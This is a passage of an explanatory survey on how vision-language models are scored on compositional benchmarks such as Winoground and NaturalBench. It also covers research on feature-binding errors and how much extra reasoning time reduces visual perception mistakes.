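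The correction ranges from none at α = 0 to full at α = 1. Values in between suit tests whose true captions tend to be more common sentences than the false ones. Researchers can estimate P(t) by averaging the caption's likelihood over thousands of training pictures, but one to three pictures of random noise worked about as well.

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed VQAScore, which uses the probability of a single word:

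$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid i,\,q(t))$$

Here q(t) is the caption put into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The model no longer has to generate the caption, so captions with common wording should have less of an advantage.

The simplest method is to ask the model a question and record only its answer. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* used GPT-3.5 to rewrite Winoground's captions as questions such as "Is the mug in the grass?" This works even for models whose developers don't release probabilities, but it doesn't distinguish a confident "yes" from a hesitant one.

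Some invented numbers for the kitchen photograph show how these methods can disagree:

| Method | "posing" (true) | "cooking" (foil) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption likelihood | 0.030 | 0.033 | Wrong |
| Caption likelihood with noise as the picture | 0.010 | 0.014 | Used for the correction |
| Corrected likelihood, α = 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | Right |
| VQAScore | 0.90 | 0.60 | Right |
| Direct question | Yes | Yes | Tie, which Winoground counts as a failure |

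The correction helps only when a model chooses between captions. When the model chooses between two pictures for one caption, the correction divides both scores by the same number, so the choice stays the same.

### One model, six Winoground scores

The two papers on scoring methods report Winoground results for LLaVA-1.5.

| Scoring method | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
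| VQ2 | 14.0% | 27.3% | 10.0% |
| Davidsonian | 21.0% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| TIFA | 22.8% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Caption likelihood | 36.3% | 37.0% | 24.8% |
| Corrected likelihood, α = 1 | 44.3% | 37.0% | 27.5% |
| VQAScore | 45.5% | 41.3% | 29.8% |

As expected, the correction raises the text score and leaves the image score at exactly 37.0%.

VQ2, Davidsonian and TIFA use a second language model to split the caption into smaller questions, which can lose the detail that matters. In one Winoground item, someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily, and the other caption swaps the two moods. Lin and colleagues found that Davidsonian generates a question about whether someone is talking on the phone, which is true of both pictures. LLaVA-1.5 also answered "yes" to 80% of Davidsonian's questions whose correct answer was "no". This bias affects VQAScore less because it only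 compares the probability of "yes" across pairs of image and caption.

The correction can also show when a high score comes from the wording. Using caption likelihood, BLIP picked the right caption for 99.4% of items on COCO Order, the ARO test with scrambled sentences. It still scored 98.6% with noise in place of the picture, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about its use of images. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, it scored 91.0% with the picture and 77.1% with noise, so the picture contributed more.

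The full correction lowered BLIP's COCO Order score to 32.4%, where chance is 20%. This probably understates how much BLIP uses the picture, because dividing by P(t) favours very rare sentences, and scrambled captions are extremely rare.

### Winoground from GPT-4V to GPT-4.1

According to Zhu and colleagues, the best Winoground group score before their own work was 58.75%. Other researchers had reached it with GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used generative model with image input, by tuning the prompts and adding intermediate steps. The table lists other group scores for comparison.

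| Model | How researchers scored it | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Cosine of the two vectors | 7.8% |
| GPT-4V | Prompted rating (VIEScore) | 34.5% |
| GPT-4V | Prompted rating (GPT4V-Eval) | 36.3% |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | VQAScore | 46.0% |
| GPT-4V | Tuned prompts and extra steps | 58.75% |
| GPT-4.1 | Probability of "yes" | 69.75% |
| Crowd workers | Share answering "yes" | 85.5% |

GPT-4V's three scores span 24 points, more than twice the gap between its best score and GPT-4.1's 69.75%. Some of GPT-4.1's improvement may therefore come from better scoring rather than a better model. GPT-4.1's 91.38% is a group matching score, so it does not belong in the table.

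Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because it was the newest GPT model available to them that provided token probabilities, which GPT-5 did not in September 2025. Researchers would have to score a model without token probabilities another way, such as by asking it direct questions, and the result would not be strictly comparable. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so its 69.75% probably understates what current models can do.

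CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues built by connecting CLIP's image encoder to the language model FlanT5, scored 46.0% on Winoground, compared with 7.8% for CLIP's own cosine similarity. This helps locate CLIP's failure, because much of the visual information that Winoground requires must be present in the encoder's patch vectors. LLaVA-1.5 has the same image encoder and training on questions about pictures but scored only 29.8% by the same method. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to FlanT5's stronger language skills and to its design, which lets the question influence how the model represents the picture.

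### Could the models have seen the answers?

Thrush and colleagues published Winoground in April 2022, so its items could have been in GPT-4.1's training data. Having seen the captions would help only if the model also knew which picture each one belongs to. The paper prints some of the pictures next to their captions, so a model trained on such pages could remember the pairings. The scores alone cannot show whether this happened.

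Tests with new pictures avoid contamination for models trained before the tests were released. Delisle and Perona, for example, generated all the pictures for CompoSET. But a lower score on CompoSET than on Winoground would not prove contamination, because CompoSET's nearly identical pictures may be harder to tell apart.

### NaturalBench: questions for which a fixed answer fails

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses Winoground's design for question answering. Each item has two photographs and two questions, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" Changing either the photograph or the question changes the answer. A model that always answers "yes" is therefore right half the time but never answers a question correctly for both photographs.

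The English part of the benchmark has 1,900 items, each with two photographs and two questions, which makes 7,600 combinations of a photograph and a question. Models get one score for answering a question correctly for both photographs, one for answering both questions about a photograph correctly, and one for getting all four answers right. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 25%, 25% and 6.25%, respectively.

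The researchers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 matched to the wrong captions. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the captions, and the researchers kept a question only if two people agreed on the answer.

NaturalBench's pairing seems to keep models from guessing the answers without seeing the pictures. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half the questions and answers from six older benchmarks, without the pictures, and tested it on the other half. It scored far above chance, and sometimes as high as LLaVA-1.5 did with pictures. When they did the same with NaturalBench, GPT-3.5 scored no better than chance.

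People scored above 90% on the benchmark. Of the 55 models tested, even leading ones such as GPT-4o scored 50 to 70 points lower. Many models gave the same answer whichever photograph they received. GPT-4o gained 10 points after training on half of the benchmark. These scores are from 2024, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

CLIP or BLIP-2 had already failed on every pair of photographs selected for the test, and many generative models of the time used CLIP's image encoder. As with MMVP, the results show that such errors exist but not how often they occur on ordinary pictures.

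### Errors that rise when objects share features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argue that many of the models' errors on pictures with several objects are binding errors. People make similar mistakes when they have to answer quickly. Someone who glimpses a green square and a red circle may report a red square. With more time, people avoid this by attending to the objects one at a time.

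Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks from psychology. The models found a green circle among red circles with perfect accuracy, however many circles there were. They did worse when they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Every wrong object shared either the colour or the shape of the target, so the models had to combine the two. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped sharply as the number rose towards 50. The number of objects alone therefore cannot explain the errors.

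For a more direct test, they asked the models to describe scenes with 8 to 15 objects and counted the "feature triplets", which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, in a set containing a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape. A model that mixes up these features might report a yellow X. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

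The counting results are harder to interpret. Accuracy dropped sharply at about six objects and was highest when every object had its own colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues think that similar objects interfere with each other in the model's representation. But the prompt asked the models to describe each object before giving the total, so some errors may have come from losing count in a long list of identical written descriptions.

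Splitting a scene into separate pictures should reduce interference, and it often helped. GPT-4V named all the features of three pairs of objects correctly in 85% of cases when the pairs shared one picture, and in every case when each pair had its own. Its accuracy in naming relations between objects rose from 80% to 91%. Gemini Ultra 1.5 gained only four points, within the margin of error, on a task that required comparing relations across pairs, so seeing the objects clearly was not enough for that task.

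Campbell and colleagues conclude that binding errors are a sign that a model represents features separately and reuses them. A model could avoid these errors by having a separate representation for every combination of features. With eight colours and eight shapes, it would need 64 of these, and what it learned about red squares would not carry over to red triangles. A model that represents colours and shapes separately needs only 16 and can handle new combinations, but it must keep track of which colour goes with which shape, and it makes binding errors when it fails to do so.

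### Pointing at one object at a time

Later studies examined this account by looking inside openly available models. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models keep track of objects by their positions, regardless of what the objects are, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal vectors for different coloured letters. Letters that shared a colour or shape had partly similar vectors. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if the model represents colour and shape separately, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if it represents each combination separately. In a search task, the model attended mainly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target, as the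 binding account predicts.

They then trained two versions of the model, one that answered immediately and one that first wrote down each object's coordinates, colour and shape. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects, but only the second still worked when there were more targets, although extra targets should make the task easier. After training on scenes with up to 10 objects, the second version could also count 11 to 15. The first version's accuracy dropped to 0% on larger counts.

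Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their evidence is limited to drawn shapes and letters. On counting in real photographs, pointing helped with larger numbers, but both versions struggled even with numbers they had trained on. The pointing version's training answers also contained much more information about each scene, which may explain part of its advantage. The study used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model by current standards, so it does not show whether the same interference causes errors in frontier models.

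### Humanity's First Exam: easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models released since July 2026 on simple questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, so the model has to bind each colour to the right letter. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in total, of which 316 have pictures and 228 are text only.

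Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group got it wrong, and they kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people solved its first question. They also keep 432 of the questions private, which protects the benchmark from the contamination possible with Winoground.

Each model answered every question six times. If a model answers question j of a family correctly c_j times out of six, its consistency score for that family is

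$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This is the chance that all sixteen answers are correct when four are drawn at random for each question. The measure is so strict that a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 for a family gets only a third of the credit, because $\binom{5}{4}/\binom{6}{4}=5/15$.

The five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest, at 92.4%. If errors were spread at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right about 60% of the time. The higher actual figure means that errors cluster on particular questions, often the same ones for different companies' models. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version.

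It is unclear how people would do on the consistency measure, because each person answered a question only once. Their accuracy on the first questions of the final families was 90.8%, below that of the best models. People and models found different kinds of questions hard. People did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-based ones (76%), measured before questions that too many people had missed were removed. On the final set, the models averaged 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical and rule-based ones.

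### Perception errors and extra reasoning time

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors. Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of errors to perception.

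If the models' errors came from bad reasoning rather than from misreading the pictures, more reasoning time should help. Kelly and colleagues compared each model at its highest reasoning setting and at a low one. The table gives consistency scores, and the average gains are calculated from the paper's results for individual question types.

| Type of question | Average gain, 18 models | Gemini 4 Carbon, low → high | GPT-6.2 Astra, low → high |
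|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and rules | 23 points | 55.1% → 97.5% | 57.2% → 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 18 points | 63.1% → 83.7% | 88.9% → 88.9% |
| Space and position | 15 points | 67.9% → 73.1% | 72.3% → 90.1% |
| Vision | 4 points | 66.8% → 69.9% | 83.7% → 90.2% |

Extra reasoning added only 1.9 points on counting objects and 4.9 on identifying colours. On visual questions as a whole, several models did slightly worse with more reasoning, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. Poor reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining visual errors. *Do You See Me* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly from a wrong perception. Asked to count the dots in certain boxes, it misread the boxes but added its figures correctly, getting seven instead of four.

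Reasoning helps more with questions about space and position, the group closest to VSR and What's Up. Scores on these questions rose by 15 points on average with reasoning, and some of the questions are text only or require tracking an object through several moves. *Humanity's First Exam* has no captions with swapped roles, so it does not show how much reasoning helps a model work out who does what to whom.

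A "perception error" can also occur when the image encoder has kept the relevant information. The judges could see only that an answer misdescribed the picture. The probes in the previous section showed that language models often fail to use visual details the encoder supplied. Longer reasoning may not help if the model keeps working from its first misreading. Pointing may work better because each step directs the model's attention back to one part of the picture.

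*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models on 387 visual tasks with and without an agent loop, which lets a model work in repeated steps instead of answering at once. With the loop, misidentified objects, people or roles fell from 181 to 147, and misread orientations fell from 117 to 93. But cases in which a model mistook overlap in the image for alignment in three-dimensional space hardly changed, from 102 to 101.
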